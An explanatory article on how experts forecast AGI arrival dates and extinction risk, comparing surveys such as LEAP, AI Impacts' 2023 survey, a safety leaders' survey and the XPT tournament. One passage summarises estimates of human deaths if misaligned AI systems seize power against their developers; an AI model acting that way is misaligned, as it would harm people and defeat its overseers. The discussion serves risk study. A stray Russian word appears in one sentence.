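# Expert disagreement about AI timelines and extinction risk, and the effects of believing in near-term catastrophe

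## What a timeline and an extinction probability say

An AI timeline is a person's probability distribution over the date at which artificial intelligence (AI) reaches some stated level of ability, though people often quote only the median, as in "AGI by 2035". P(doom) is a person's probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. Forecasts from researchers, company leaders, economists and professional forecasters range from a few years to more than a century for the date, and from well under 1% to more than 25% for the disaster. Some of this spread is real disagreement, and some arises because people use the same term while answering different questions.

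### The milestones

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most intellectual or economic work at least as well as people. This is too loose for a survey because "most" has no agreed threshold, so survey researchers write their own definitions.

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked 2,778 researchers who had published machine-learning papers about two milestones. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists once "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Full automation of labour comes when someone could build machines that do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. For both, respondents had to judge feasibility and ignore whether anyone would adopt the machines. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, coined the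 term HLMI with a less demanding definition, a machine that can do most human professions as well as a typical human. They also give Bostrom's definition of superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually every domain of interest.

A newer definition comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a group of 339 experts whose monthly forecasts Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues began to collect in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). For its AGI question, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) requires a system on the market that beats a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do this at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

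AGI, superintelligence and high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) could arrive years apart, as one task shows. Grace and colleagues asked when a machine could install the electrical wiring in a new house from a one-sentence instruction, without further human help. In late 2023 the combined answer was 17 years, and only three of the 39 tasks on their list had a later date. Suppose that by 2030 an AI system outperforms nearly all engineers and lawyers and can draw a faultless wiring plan, but no robot can pull cable through a wall. AGI as LEAP defines it would have arrived, and superintelligence might have too, since Bostrom's definition concerns only cognition. HLMI as Grace and colleagues define it would not have arrived, because it requires machines to do every task, including wiring a house. (Under the older definition of HLMI, the answer depends on whether the professions outside the manual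 trades amount to "most" professions.) If a laboratory built the robot in 2040 but it cost more per house than an electrician, HLMI would still be a few years away, and licensing boards and insurers might keep the robot off building sites for another decade after that.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, distinguishes between when a capability exists, when it is deployed, and when society measurably changes. Computer scientists mostly forecast the capability and economists the social change, so a researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 can both be right. The length of the gap is uncertain. Productivity across American manufacturing took two to four decades to rise after factories first adopted electricity, while ChatGPT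 had 100 million users within two months.

The 50% dates that Grace and colleagues obtained for HLMI and full automation of labour lie about 70 years apart, a gap that the definitions do not explain. A machine that can do every task can presumably do every occupation, so the two should arrive close together. Grace and colleagues do not know why the dates differ so much. Respondents saw questions about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, before the one on full automation, which may have made them think about obstacles. Some may also have pictured actual adoption, which the question's wording had ruled out. That would be an easy mistake to make, and Sarma and colleagues make it when they describe the full-automation date as one that requires deployment.

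### The bad outcomes

Extinction means that no human being is left. The term "existential catastrophe" is broader. It covers both extinction and disempowerment, the permanent loss of humanity's control over its future, in which people might still be alive and even comfortable. A global catastrophe is defined by the number of deaths. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) sets the threshold at more than 10% of the people alive at the start of a five-year period, currently about 800 million. Humanity could recover from that. The word "catastrophic" on its own has no fixed threshold, and in an expert study by MIT FutureTech the highest grade of severity starts at one million deaths.

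Someone could, without contradiction, put the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI this century at 20%, a global catastrophe at 12% and extinction at 5%. In many of the bad futures she considers, AI systems take over and let people live. In a few others, an engineered pandemic kills a billion people and the survivors rebuild. A journalist could quote any of the three numbers as her P(doom).

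In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt, who works on AI safety, estimates the chance of human extinction if misaligned AI systems seize effectively all power. Misaligned here means acting flagrantly against their developers' intentions. The estimate is about 25%, with some 15 percentage points from industrial expansion that leaves no room for human life, 4 from systems that actively want people dead, and about 5 from killing to win or keep power. Greenblatt expects roughly a third of people to die in the other 75% of cases, which makes the expected death toll about half of humanity. Someone who accepted all these estimates and thought takeover was 20% likely would put the chance of extinction by this route at 5%.

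The result depends heavily on a guess that AI systems inclined to take over would probably (85%) still care slightly about keeping humans alive, since doing so would take very few of their resources. A commenter who accepted the general argument put that probability at no more than 10 to 15%. Greenblatt calls the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative.

Surveys often combine extinction with other outcomes in a single question. Grace and colleagues asked three questions about extinction, and each also covered "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", so none of the answers is a probability of extinction alone. Only one of the questions set a time limit (100 years).

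### Reading a forecast

A hypothetical forecaster imagines ten futures that seem equally likely to her. AGI arrives in eight of them, in 2028, 2030, 2032, 2035, 2040, 2050, 2065 and 2080. It never arrives in the other two.

Her median is 2040, because by then AGI has arrived in five futures out of ten. Her 10th percentile is 2028 and her 80th is 2080. The early date matters in practice as well as the median, because she may think AGI unlikely this decade and still see reason to prepare for it. Her forecast has no mean, or ordinary average, because two of the ten futures have no arrival date. Without those two, the mean is 2045. If she then moves her latest arrival from 2080 to 2160, the mean rises to 2055 but the median does not change. Means tend to be later than medians because arrival dates cannot be in the past but can be indefinitely far in the future.

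Leaving out the two futures in which AGI never arrives also moves the median five years earlier, because AGI has arrived in half of the remaining futures by 2035. That date is a conditional forecast, which holds only if AGI arrives at some point, and readers easily miss that condition. LEAP's headline date is also conditional. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and 2050 as the median year if they do. Someone who held both views would reach a 50% chance overall only when the conditional chance reached 62.5% (0.5 divided by 0.8), some years after 2050.

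Probabilities of disaster combine in the same way. If the invented forecaster thinks that AGI would have a 10% chance of causing extinction if it existed, and that AI cannot cause extinction without it, her overall figure is 0.8 × 0.1, or 8%. Someone who agreed with her on both points but thought AGI less likely to arrive would report a lower figure. Forecasts can also be conditional on the speed of AI progress. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts for the probability of a global catastrophe from AI by 2100, the median answer was 2% assuming slow progress and 10% assuming rapid progress.

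A survey's result also depends on how the answers are combined. The "median expert" is the respondent whose answer to a given question falls in the middle, and may be a different person for the next question. Grace and colleagues instead fitted a smooth curve through three points from each respondent, averaged the curves, and reported the year in which the average curve crosses 50%. Half of their respondents named years for given probabilities, and the other half gave probabilities for given years. This difference ought not to matter, but the estimated time to HLMI was 17 years with one format and 34 with the other.

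### Probabilities for something that can happen only once

For an event that can happen at most once, such as human extinction, a probability is a degree of belief, meaning how likely a person thinks the event is. It can't be checked by repetition, unlike a 40% chance of drawing a white ball from an urn, which should produce about 40 white balls in 100 draws. Other people can still test a forecaster's calibration, though not the single belief, by checking whether about a fifth of the things the forecaster called 20% likely came true.

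Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objects to using such numbers for extinction. Gold was responding to Evan Hubinger of the AI company Anthropic, who had put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Gold argues that most people take a figure like that for an expert's estimate based on evidence. But nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI, and no field has a record of predicting one. Epidemiologists in the COVID debates could at least draw comparisons with earlier outbreaks. Gold wants researchers to keep warning people but leave out the number.

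In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) call estimates of AI extinction risk "feelings dressed up as numbers". A forecaster can base a probability on past cases, as car insurers do, or on a theory of how the event comes about. Asteroid risk has some of both, since astronomers can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts to the rare large ones. AI extinction has neither, so the only remaining reason to trust an estimate is the forecaster's track record. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a track record reveals little about how well someone estimates rare risks. Suppose one forecaster gives the true probability of every event, and a second does the same but never goes below 1%. Under the Brier score, a standard measure based on squared errors, it would take on the order of a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the first would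 score better. A forecaster who says 1% when the true probability is one in a million can therefore still have an excellent record.

The best reply is *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, by the blogger Scott Alexander at Astral Codex Ten. Nobody minds if an engineer who has studied the rockets calls a Mars landing by 2050 "very unlikely", but the same words also describe reaching Pluto or the Andromeda galaxy by then. A percentage expresses the same kind of judgement more precisely. Giving one doesn't imply much knowledge, since the probability of heads is 50% both for a fair coin and for a coin biased in an unknown direction. Anyone who wants to know how much thought went into a figure can ask. Alexander adds that people who often use probabilities tend to be well calibrated, and that rounding off the best forecasters' figures makes them less accurate.

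Others have tried to answer the objection directly. In *AI Reference Classes*, Freitas-Groff (2023) collected past events that might be comparable to an AI takeover and found AI control over the world far more likely than human extinction. He описывает the exercise as rough and dependent on subjective judgments. Molly Hickman of the forecasting site Metaculus argues in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* that numerical forecasts at least let outsiders track who is right about AI progress.

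Alexander is right that these probabilities mean something. "Ten per cent" is a clearer report of what a researcher believes than "a serious risk", and an official who dismisses the danger is also relying on a probability, a low one that nobody has written down. The objection that the figures may be inaccurate still stands, because forecasters have shown good calibration only on questions that resolve within a few years. Alexander himself grants that people should be less confident in their figures on AI than in those on Mars. It makes little sense to argue over whether the risk is 5% or 8%, but two people who say 0.1% and 10% do disagree about the world, and it is worth finding out why.

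### Who counts as an expert

The figures are judgements, so it matters a good deal who made them. Researchers who publish on machine learning know the technology but have no known skill at forecasting, as Grace and colleagues say of their own respondents. AI safety researchers have usually thought longest about how AI could end in disaster, but many of them chose the work because they already feared it. Staff at AI companies see systems before the public does, but their careers, and often the value of their shares, depend on those systems. Economists know how slowly technologies tend to spread. Superforecasters have proved their accuracy in tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions, but may have no special knowledge of AI. The make-up of a mixed panel may not be what a reader expects. Of the 277 experts who answered LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 63 were computer scientists and 97 were research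 staff at policy think tanks.

Müller and Bostrom conducted an early survey in 2012 and 2013 and received 170 replies from four groups. Participants from AGI conferences gave existential catastrophe an average probability of 24%, while the most-cited AI authors gave it 8%. Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, pointed out that the conference participants supplied 72 of the replies and the most-cited authors only 29. The combined figure therefore leaned towards the more worried group.

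Timelines also depend on who is surveyed. For *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018, and every forecast differed significantly depending on which conference people had attended. Beliefs also influence who ends up in each group. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people who think AI will change the world are more likely to go into AI, and inside the safety community a high P(doom) can signal commitment. Among the respondents of Grace and colleagues, 71% of those who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance, compared with 34% of those who had thought little about them. The survey can't show whether thinking about such machines makes people worry or whether people who already worry think about them more. Respondents in universities and in industry, however,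 gave the same median probability of extinction or disempowerment.

Self-selection does not explain every gap, though. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that forecasters also lean towards worry, because their circles overlap with effective altruism, a movement much concerned with extinction risks. Yet in the 2022 tournament they discuss, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction by AI before 2100 was 0.38% and the AI experts' was 3%, even after the two groups had spent months trying to persuade each other.

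## How far experts disagree about when advanced AI will arrive

Forecasts can be spread out both because forecasters disagree with each other and because each forecaster is unsure. Suppose one forecaster thinks AGI is equally likely to arrive in 2030 or 2050, and a second thinks it is equally likely to arrive in 2050 or 2070. Their average dates are 2040 and 2060, so they disagree by 20 years, and each is uncertain by 10 years either way.

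The law of total variance separates the two. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and for a pool of forecasts that all count equally:

total variance = average variance within one person's forecast + variance of people's mean dates

In the example, both terms equal 10², or 100. The pooled dates (2030, 2050, 2050 and 2070) have a mean of 2050, and their variance is the sum of the two terms, (20² + 0 + 0 + 20²) / 4 = 200. Disagreement therefore accounts for half of the variation. Murphy and colleagues found a similar split in LEAP's forecasts, with roughly half of the variation coming from disagreement between experts and the rest from the uncertainty of individual experts. If every expert on the panel held the same forecast, with a typical expert's uncertainty, the standard deviation, which measures spread in years, would fall by only about 30% (from 14 years to 10 in the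 example).

Experts differ widely from one another, and a single expert can also be very uncertain. When LEAP's experts forecast what share of US sales of newly approved drugs would come from AI-discovered drugs in 2040, the top quarter said 50% or more and the bottom quarter said 10% or less. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, is known for warning that advanced AI could come very soon. Yet in January 2026 he gave superintelligence a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 90% chance of arriving by 2195.

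Published ranges usually show either how unsure a typical expert is or how far apart experts are, and the two are easy to confuse. LEAP's experts give AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, which shows how unsure a typical expert is. In a survey of AI safety leaders, the leaders' median dates have quartiles of 2031 and 2036, which show how much the leaders differ from each other. That five-year range does not mean that any of the leaders is sure of the date to within five years.

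### LEAP's experts and superforecasters

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel started in June 2025 and is due to run for three years. Its 339 experts are 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions. Most of the questions are about outcomes that the organisers can check later to see who was accurate.

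The eighth wave ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about AI that outperforms strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work. Experts' median date was 2050 and superforecasters' was 2047, in both cases on the condition that AGI arrives before 2100, to which both groups gave 80%. Multiplying by that 80% gives a rough unconditional forecast for the experts: a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The 50% point would fall in the late 2050s. (The calculation is rough because these are medians of separate answers, and no single expert need hold all of them.)

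The three-year gap between experts and superforecasters means little, because the typical expert's own range is 26 years wide. The two groups used to be further apart. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters gave a 20.5% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would have affirmed by 2050 that AGI exists, and experts gave 45.5%, though no more than 15 experts answered. In LEAP's first three waves, superforecasters expected less progress than experts on 26% of questions and more on only 4%. By the spring of 2026, superforecasters gave a little over a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, on the same rough calculation. That is about double their tournament estimate, but the increase may partly reflect differences in definitions and participants between the tournament and the panel.

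Superforecasters and experts who answered both in mid-2025 and in the eighth wave, nine months later, raised their average forecasts of AI's impact by 2040. They rated that impact on the statistician Nate Silver's ten-level scale of technologies, where level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, and level 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity. The superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06.

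The panel's forecasts may already have been falling behind AI progress while the survey was open. One question used a benchmark from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. The benchmark measures the length of the software tasks that a model completes 80% of the time, based on how long a human expert would need for them. The best figure was 1.5 hours when the survey wave opened, and the experts' median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the wave had closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos model.

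Profession explains little of the disagreement. In the first three waves, the organisers compared the answers of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy experts, two groups at a time, on each question. Of 408 comparisons, 32 (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference, when chance alone would produce about 5%. Each profession on this panel included both sceptics and enthusiasts, although economists are often said to be sceptical about AI and company staff to be excited. Only 20 of the 76 industry respondents worked for one of five leading AI companies, so the result may not hold for those companies' staff.

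The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all forecast advanced AI before the date to which LEAP's typical expert gives a 25% chance. In January 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected AI that was better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027, and Sam Altman of OpenAI thought AGI would probably come before Donald Trump's second term ends in January 2029. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was more cautious, forecasting five to ten years from August 2025.

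### A vote share that became a probability

One of LEAP's best-known results needed correcting. In the first wave, the organisers described three scenarios for the end of 2030. In the slow one, AI can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and some homes have a robot that makes coffee. In the rapid one, AI outcompetes any human software engineer and does years of research in days or weeks. They then asked what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario as the best match at the end of 2030. The average answer was 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow.

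*Introducing LEAP*, the announcement of the panel, presented the first figure as a 23% chance of rapid progress, but the question had asked what share of the panel would choose the rapid scenario. A pollster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may think the candidate is nearly certain to win. Similarly, a panellist might be sure that progress will be moderate but answer 23% because she expects that share of her colleagues to be impressed enough to call it rapid, even though she thinks it very unlikely that most of the panel will. A panellist who sees a 51% chance of an unmistakable explosion in AI's abilities, and otherwise expects hardly any progress, would not know what to answer, because she thinks either nearly everyone or nearly no one will choose "rapid".

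A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum made this objection in November 2025. One of the LEAP report's authors at first defended the probability wording, explaining that the organisers ask about the panel's later verdict so that they can reward accurate forecasters. The blogger titotal then persuaded the institute that it had made an error. By 2 December it had reworded the report and the announcement, which now describe the 23% as the share of the panel that the average expert expects to choose the rapid scenario.

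The same critic objected that even the "slow" scenario describes considerable progress, which leaves no option for someone who expects less. The LEAP author replied that such a person can still choose it as the best match, and that some panellists thought the slow scenario had already come true. Those panellists and the critic disagreed about what AI could already do in 2025, the starting point for any forecast.

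The AGI question in the eighth wave also depends on the panel's later verdict, but it does not have this flaw. The organisers asked for the probability that more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists, so the 80% is a real probability, though of that agreement rather than of AGI existing. A more recent wave avoids the problem by asking experts for forecasts that assume a given scenario. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expects tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 1.65 million people in 2050 if AI progress is slow, and 500,000 if it is rapid.

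### AI safety leaders

Of the groups surveyed, people who work on preventing an AI catastrophe gave the shortest timelines. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in that field, surveyed the people about to attend. Fifty-nine agreed to have their answers published.

They forecast when AI could fully automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, doing each better and more cheaply than a human worker. As in the survey of AI authors, the question was whether this would be feasible, regardless of whether employers adopted it. The median date for a 50% chance was 2033. The 59 forecasters' dates ranged from 2027 to 2045, with 22% at 2030 or earlier and 73% at 2035 or earlier.

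Forty-eight of the leaders also gave the year by which they saw a 25% chance of AGI, and the median was 2030. The typical leader's estimated chance rises from 25% to 50% in about three years, while the typical LEAP expert's takes 11 years, from 2039 to 2050. So the leaders expect AGI sooner and are also more certain that it will come soon.

The 90% threshold includes a lot of physical work. One respondent said their answer would have been one to three years earlier for computer jobs alone, because they expected robots to take longer, and others made similar comments. Under a definition like LEAP's, which excludes physical tasks, the leaders' median would probably be around 2031.

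### The 2023 survey of AI authors

The largest of the three surveys is three years old. In October 2023 AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading venues for AI research, and 2,778 of them (15%) took part. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, defends its methods in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, so that people with strong opinions about AI risk would have no special reason to reply. AI Impacts also paid respondents, to attract people without strong opinions. Each person saw a random selection of the questions. Researchers with a first degree from Asia were somewhat less likely to respond and tended to expect high-level machine intelligence earlier, so a representative sample would probably have given a slightly earlier date.

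Grace and colleagues reported a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, if science continued without disruption. In their 2022 survey, which used almost identical questions, that date was 2060. The 50% date for machines that could do every occupation was 2116, down from 2164 in the 2022 survey.

An occupation is made up of tasks, so the definitions alone should not put these two dates 69 years apart, though the LEAP author who defended the scenario question thinks this can reasonably be disputed. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the gap can't come from one question having gone to more optimistic people, which means the wording itself changed the answers.

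The effect is larger for more distant dates. The dates for a 10% chance, 2027 and 2037, are only ten years apart. This is probably because people have some sense of what AI may do in the next decade but very little sense of what it may do after that, so they rely on whatever the question brings to mind. Someone who reads "every task" may think of a list that machines are steadily getting through, while "every occupation" brings to mind nurses, judges and priests. Sarma and colleagues note that framing can move a date by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same.

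How analysts process the answers also affects the result. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that fitting a curve to each respondent's three points and combining the curves both require judgement. Suppose a respondent gives probabilities of 10%, 20% and 35% for three years. Her 50% date falls after the last of those years, so it depends on the shape of the curve the analyst chose. This must matter most for the occupations question, where the combined date was 93 years away.

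For these reasons, 2047 is a poor summary of what AI researchers believed in 2023. They also disagreed widely. One reader estimated from the published graph that the middle half of their 50% dates, for tasks or occupations, ran from around 2045 to beyond 2120.

AI Impacts surveyed the same population again in 2024. In October 2025 Grace described the results as "coming soon", but they do not appear to have been published yet.

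### Which differences survive

The table gives the date at which each group's forecast reaches 50%.

| Group and time of survey | What would have to exist | 50% date |
|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, April–May 2026 | AI on the market that beats 90th-percentile professionals on 90% of non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost | 2050, if before 2100 |
| LEAP superforecasters, April–May 2026 | The same | 2047, if before 2100 |
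| AI safety leaders, February 2026 | AI able to automate over 90% of 2025 jobs, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people | 2033 |
| AI authors, October 2023 | Machines able to do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047, if science is not disrupted |
| AI authors, October 2023 | Machines able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 2116, if science is not disrupted |

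The AI authors' date of 2047 is close to the 2050 given by LEAP's experts largely by coincidence. The AI authors' milestone is much harder to reach, because it covers every physical task, and a different wording would have moved their date into the next century. Respondents to Müller and Bostrom's survey in 2012 and 2013 put the even chance at around 2040 to 2050, and that similarity is also largely a coincidence. These dates are not good evidence that experts have stuck to mid-century for over a decade, because when AI Impacts put the same question to the same kind of people twice, 14 months apart, the date moved by 13 years.

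That shift also makes it hard to say whether AI authors and safety leaders still disagree. Their forecasts are 14 years apart, but the authors gave theirs more than two years earlier and for a harder milestone. If the authors' forecast shifted by as much again, the two would nearly match.

The gap between the safety leaders and LEAP's experts is more reliable. The two groups answered within three months of each other, and most of the differences in definition should have made LEAP's date the earlier one, since its AGI needs no robots and may cost five times as much as a person. The condition attached to LEAP's date should also have made it earlier. Without the physical jobs and the condition, the gap runs from roughly 2031 to the late 2050s, which is wider than the 17 years in the table. LEAP's definition is stricter in some ways, because it requires a product on the market, performance at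 the 90th percentile and agreement from a majority of the panel. Those requirements might add several years to LEAP's date, but they are unlikely to add 25.

Sarma and colleagues similarly find in their review of the field that differing definitions account for some of the disagreement, but that people with similar training, who work in the same organisations and look at the same data, often still disagree widely.

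All these surveys predate the latest evidence, as does a March 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) on whether present methods can lead to AGI. Voss (2026), in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*, reports that 76% of its 475 respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to achieve AGI, and links this to diminishing returns from hardware and a shortage of good training data. In the same month, Benjamin Todd argued that four drivers of progress would keep working: pretraining on large amounts of data, reinforcement learning, giving models longer to compute an answer, and software that lets them act as agents. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds that all four did, and that his own projections for the end of 2026 were too low. The AAAI respondents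 could still be right that scaling will fall short of AGI, but it has not stalled so far.

In November 2026, several well-known people moved their forecasts earlier after a METR report on AI research and development. Mowshowitz (2026) collects their revisions in *Quickly, There's No Time*. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, the safety researcher Paul Christiano expects very rapid progress very soon, and the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has updated its timelines. Croxton (2026) reports in *'I was seriously wrong'* that some experts think superintelligent AI could arrive as early as 2027. Mowshowitz also finds many sceptics who did not change their views after the report. The LEAP panel gave its forecast of 2050 six months before these revisions. The panel might well give an earlier year today, but so might the safety leaders, so it is unclear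 whether the gap between the two groups has narrowed.

The remaining explanation is selection, which accounts for much of the difference between the two medians. Someone who thinks AGI is a century away has little reason to build a career on preventing an AI catastrophe, so they are unlikely to attend a summit about it. One critic of the survey also objected that the organisers had partly invited people who already shared a set of ideas, and had then given them memos by some of its central figures to read. An organiser replied that many attendees had probably answered the survey before reading any memos. The critic was mainly concerned about the answers on how to spend resources, but the point about invitations also applies to timelines. LEAP's organisers also chose their experts, though from a much wider field.

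So 2033 is not a fair estimate of what experts in general believe. But the two groups still disagree, however their members were selected. All 59 safety leaders named 2045 or earlier, while half of LEAP's experts named 2050 or later, even on the assumption that AGI will arrive this century.

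## How far experts disagree about the risk of extinction

Experts disagree even more about the size of the risk than about AI timelines. The medians in the table run from 0.38% to 25%, and individual answers run from zero to near certainty. Most of the groups answered different questions, so each figure has to be read alongside the outcome and period it covers. The tournament in the table is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022.

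| Group and time | Outcome | Period | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI authors, October 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, through AI | No limit | 5% |
| AI authors, October 2023 | The same | 100 years | 5% |
| AI safety leaders, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, from any cause | By 2100 | 25% |
| LEAP experts, May–June 2026 | Death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, through AI | By 2100 | 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if rapid |
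| XPT experts on AI, 2022 | Extinction, or fewer than 5,000 people left, through AI | By 2100 | 3% |
| XPT superforecasters, 2022 | The same | By 2100 | 0.38% |

### AI authors and safety leaders

Grace and colleagues asked about extinction in three versions of a question, and each AI researcher saw only one. The simplest version specified no cause beyond "future AI advances", and its 1,321 respondents gave a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very high figures. Depending on the version, 41% to 51% of respondents gave a probability of 10% or more.

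When the question added a limit of 100 years, the median stayed at 5% and the mean was 14.4%. The remaining version named human inability to control advanced AI as the cause, and its median was 10% and its mean 19.4%. These answers are inconsistent, because extinction through loss of control can't be more likely than extinction through AI in general. Respondents got their version at random, so the groups should have held similar views. The difference probably comes from the wording, since naming a cause makes the outcome easier to picture.

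Nearly all respondents also divided 100% among the possible long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), from extremely good to extremely bad, assuming it will exist. They gave "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" a median of 5% and a mean of 9%. This mean was lower than for any version of the extinction question, even though assuming that HLMI will exist should have raised it. Perhaps people assign less probability to extinction when they have to take it from other outcomes.

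About 68% of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of this group still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. A newspaper could therefore accurately describe the same researcher as hopeful about AI or as seeing a 5% risk of disaster.

The 59 AI safety leaders who answered in February 2026 gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. The middle half of their answers ran from 14% to 50%, and nine leaders gave 70% or more. The lowest answer was 5%, which was also the median answer among AI authors. The question did not mention AI, so the figures also cover nuclear war and pandemics, though most people at such a meeting worry mainly about AI.

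Much of the 25% may reflect the risk of disempowerment rather than extinction. One leader put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance that people would permanently lose control. Another would not count a future as disempowerment if humans' considered preferences still had a major influence on it, even if no humans like those alive today remained. Two leaders could therefore expect the same future and give very different answers.

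Leaders with shorter timelines tended to give higher risks, but the correlation was only −0.25, so differences in timelines statistically account for about 6% of the variation in their risk estimates. The leaders' dates all lie within 18 years of each other, which limits how strong the correlation could be. Even so, most of the disagreement in this group must be about what happens once AGI exists.

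### Large numbers of deaths

In LEAP's ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts about the risk of a global catastrophe, which, unlike extinction, many people could survive. If AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, the median expert gives a 0.08% chance that AI will cause such a catastrophe by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If AI matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, the median estimates are 1%, 5% and 10% for the same years.

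The experts' overall forecast would also depend on how likely they think each kind of progress is, so neither set gives that forecast. The expected vote shares from LEAP's first wave can't be used as weights.

The panel also gave probabilities for a catastrophe of this size from any cause. The median expert attributed about two thirds of the total risk this century to AI if AI progress is rapid, and about 30% if it is slow. Some of the disagreement about AI's share was about classification. If a terrorist group used an AI system to design a virus that killed a billion people, one forecaster might count that as an AI catastrophe and another as a pandemic, even if they agreed on how likely it was. Forecasters who gave AI a large share argued that AI is becoming so involved in every path to catastrophe that it is hard to imagine one without it. Others treated pandemics and wars as substantial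 risks in their own right.

Superforecasters gave a higher probability than experts did to a less extreme kind of harm. For an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050, the median superforecaster gave 70%, the median expert 62% and the median member of the public 35%.

Some of the most alarming headlines are explained by a lower threshold for catastrophe. The University of Queensland (2026), reporting on the expert study it ran with MIT FutureTech, announced that 18 of 24 AI risks each had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome if nobody acts within five years. That study counts a million deaths as a catastrophe, a threshold about 800 times lower than LEAP's. It also counts losses of more than $100 billion, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights. Because the two studies define catastrophe so differently, both groups of experts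 could be right.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

An ordinary forecasting tournament rewards people after the outcome is known, so it couldn't reward anyone for correctly forecasting extinction. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) points out that such tournaments also suit extinction badly because feedback is slow and nobody knows which near-term events would be good proxies for the long-run outcome.

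The XPT was an attempt to get round this. From June to October 2022, 80 experts and 89 superforecasters made forecasts about AI, nuclear weapons, disease and dozens of related questions. They worked first alone, then in separate teams of experts and superforecasters, and then in mixed teams. In the fourth stage, each team could read another team's arguments and revise its forecasts again. Participants could win prizes for explanations that improved other people's forecasts.

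For dates after 2030, the organisers used reciprocal scoring. Participants gave their own forecasts, but were scored on how well they predicted the median forecasts of the other superforecasters and experts. For example, the median forecast for extinction through AI was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among experts. Someone who predicted medians of 0.5% and 4% would score well, and her own forecast of 2% would not count against her. The hope is that people who understand how others reason are also better at forecasting the distant future.

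In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the organisers report medians for extinction from any cause by 2100 of 6% among experts and 1% among superforecasters. For a global catastrophe the medians were 20% and 9%. The two groups were furthest apart on AI. How far apart depends on the period and on whether one subtracts or divides:

| Extinction through AI | Experts on AI | Superforecasters | Ratio |
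|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.02% | 0.0001% | 200 |
| By 2050 | 1.1% | 0.03% | 37 |
| By 2100 | 3% | 0.38% | 8 |

The gap in percentage points grows with time, while the ratio falls. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) note in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the specialists were especially pessimistic about long-run threats from AI.

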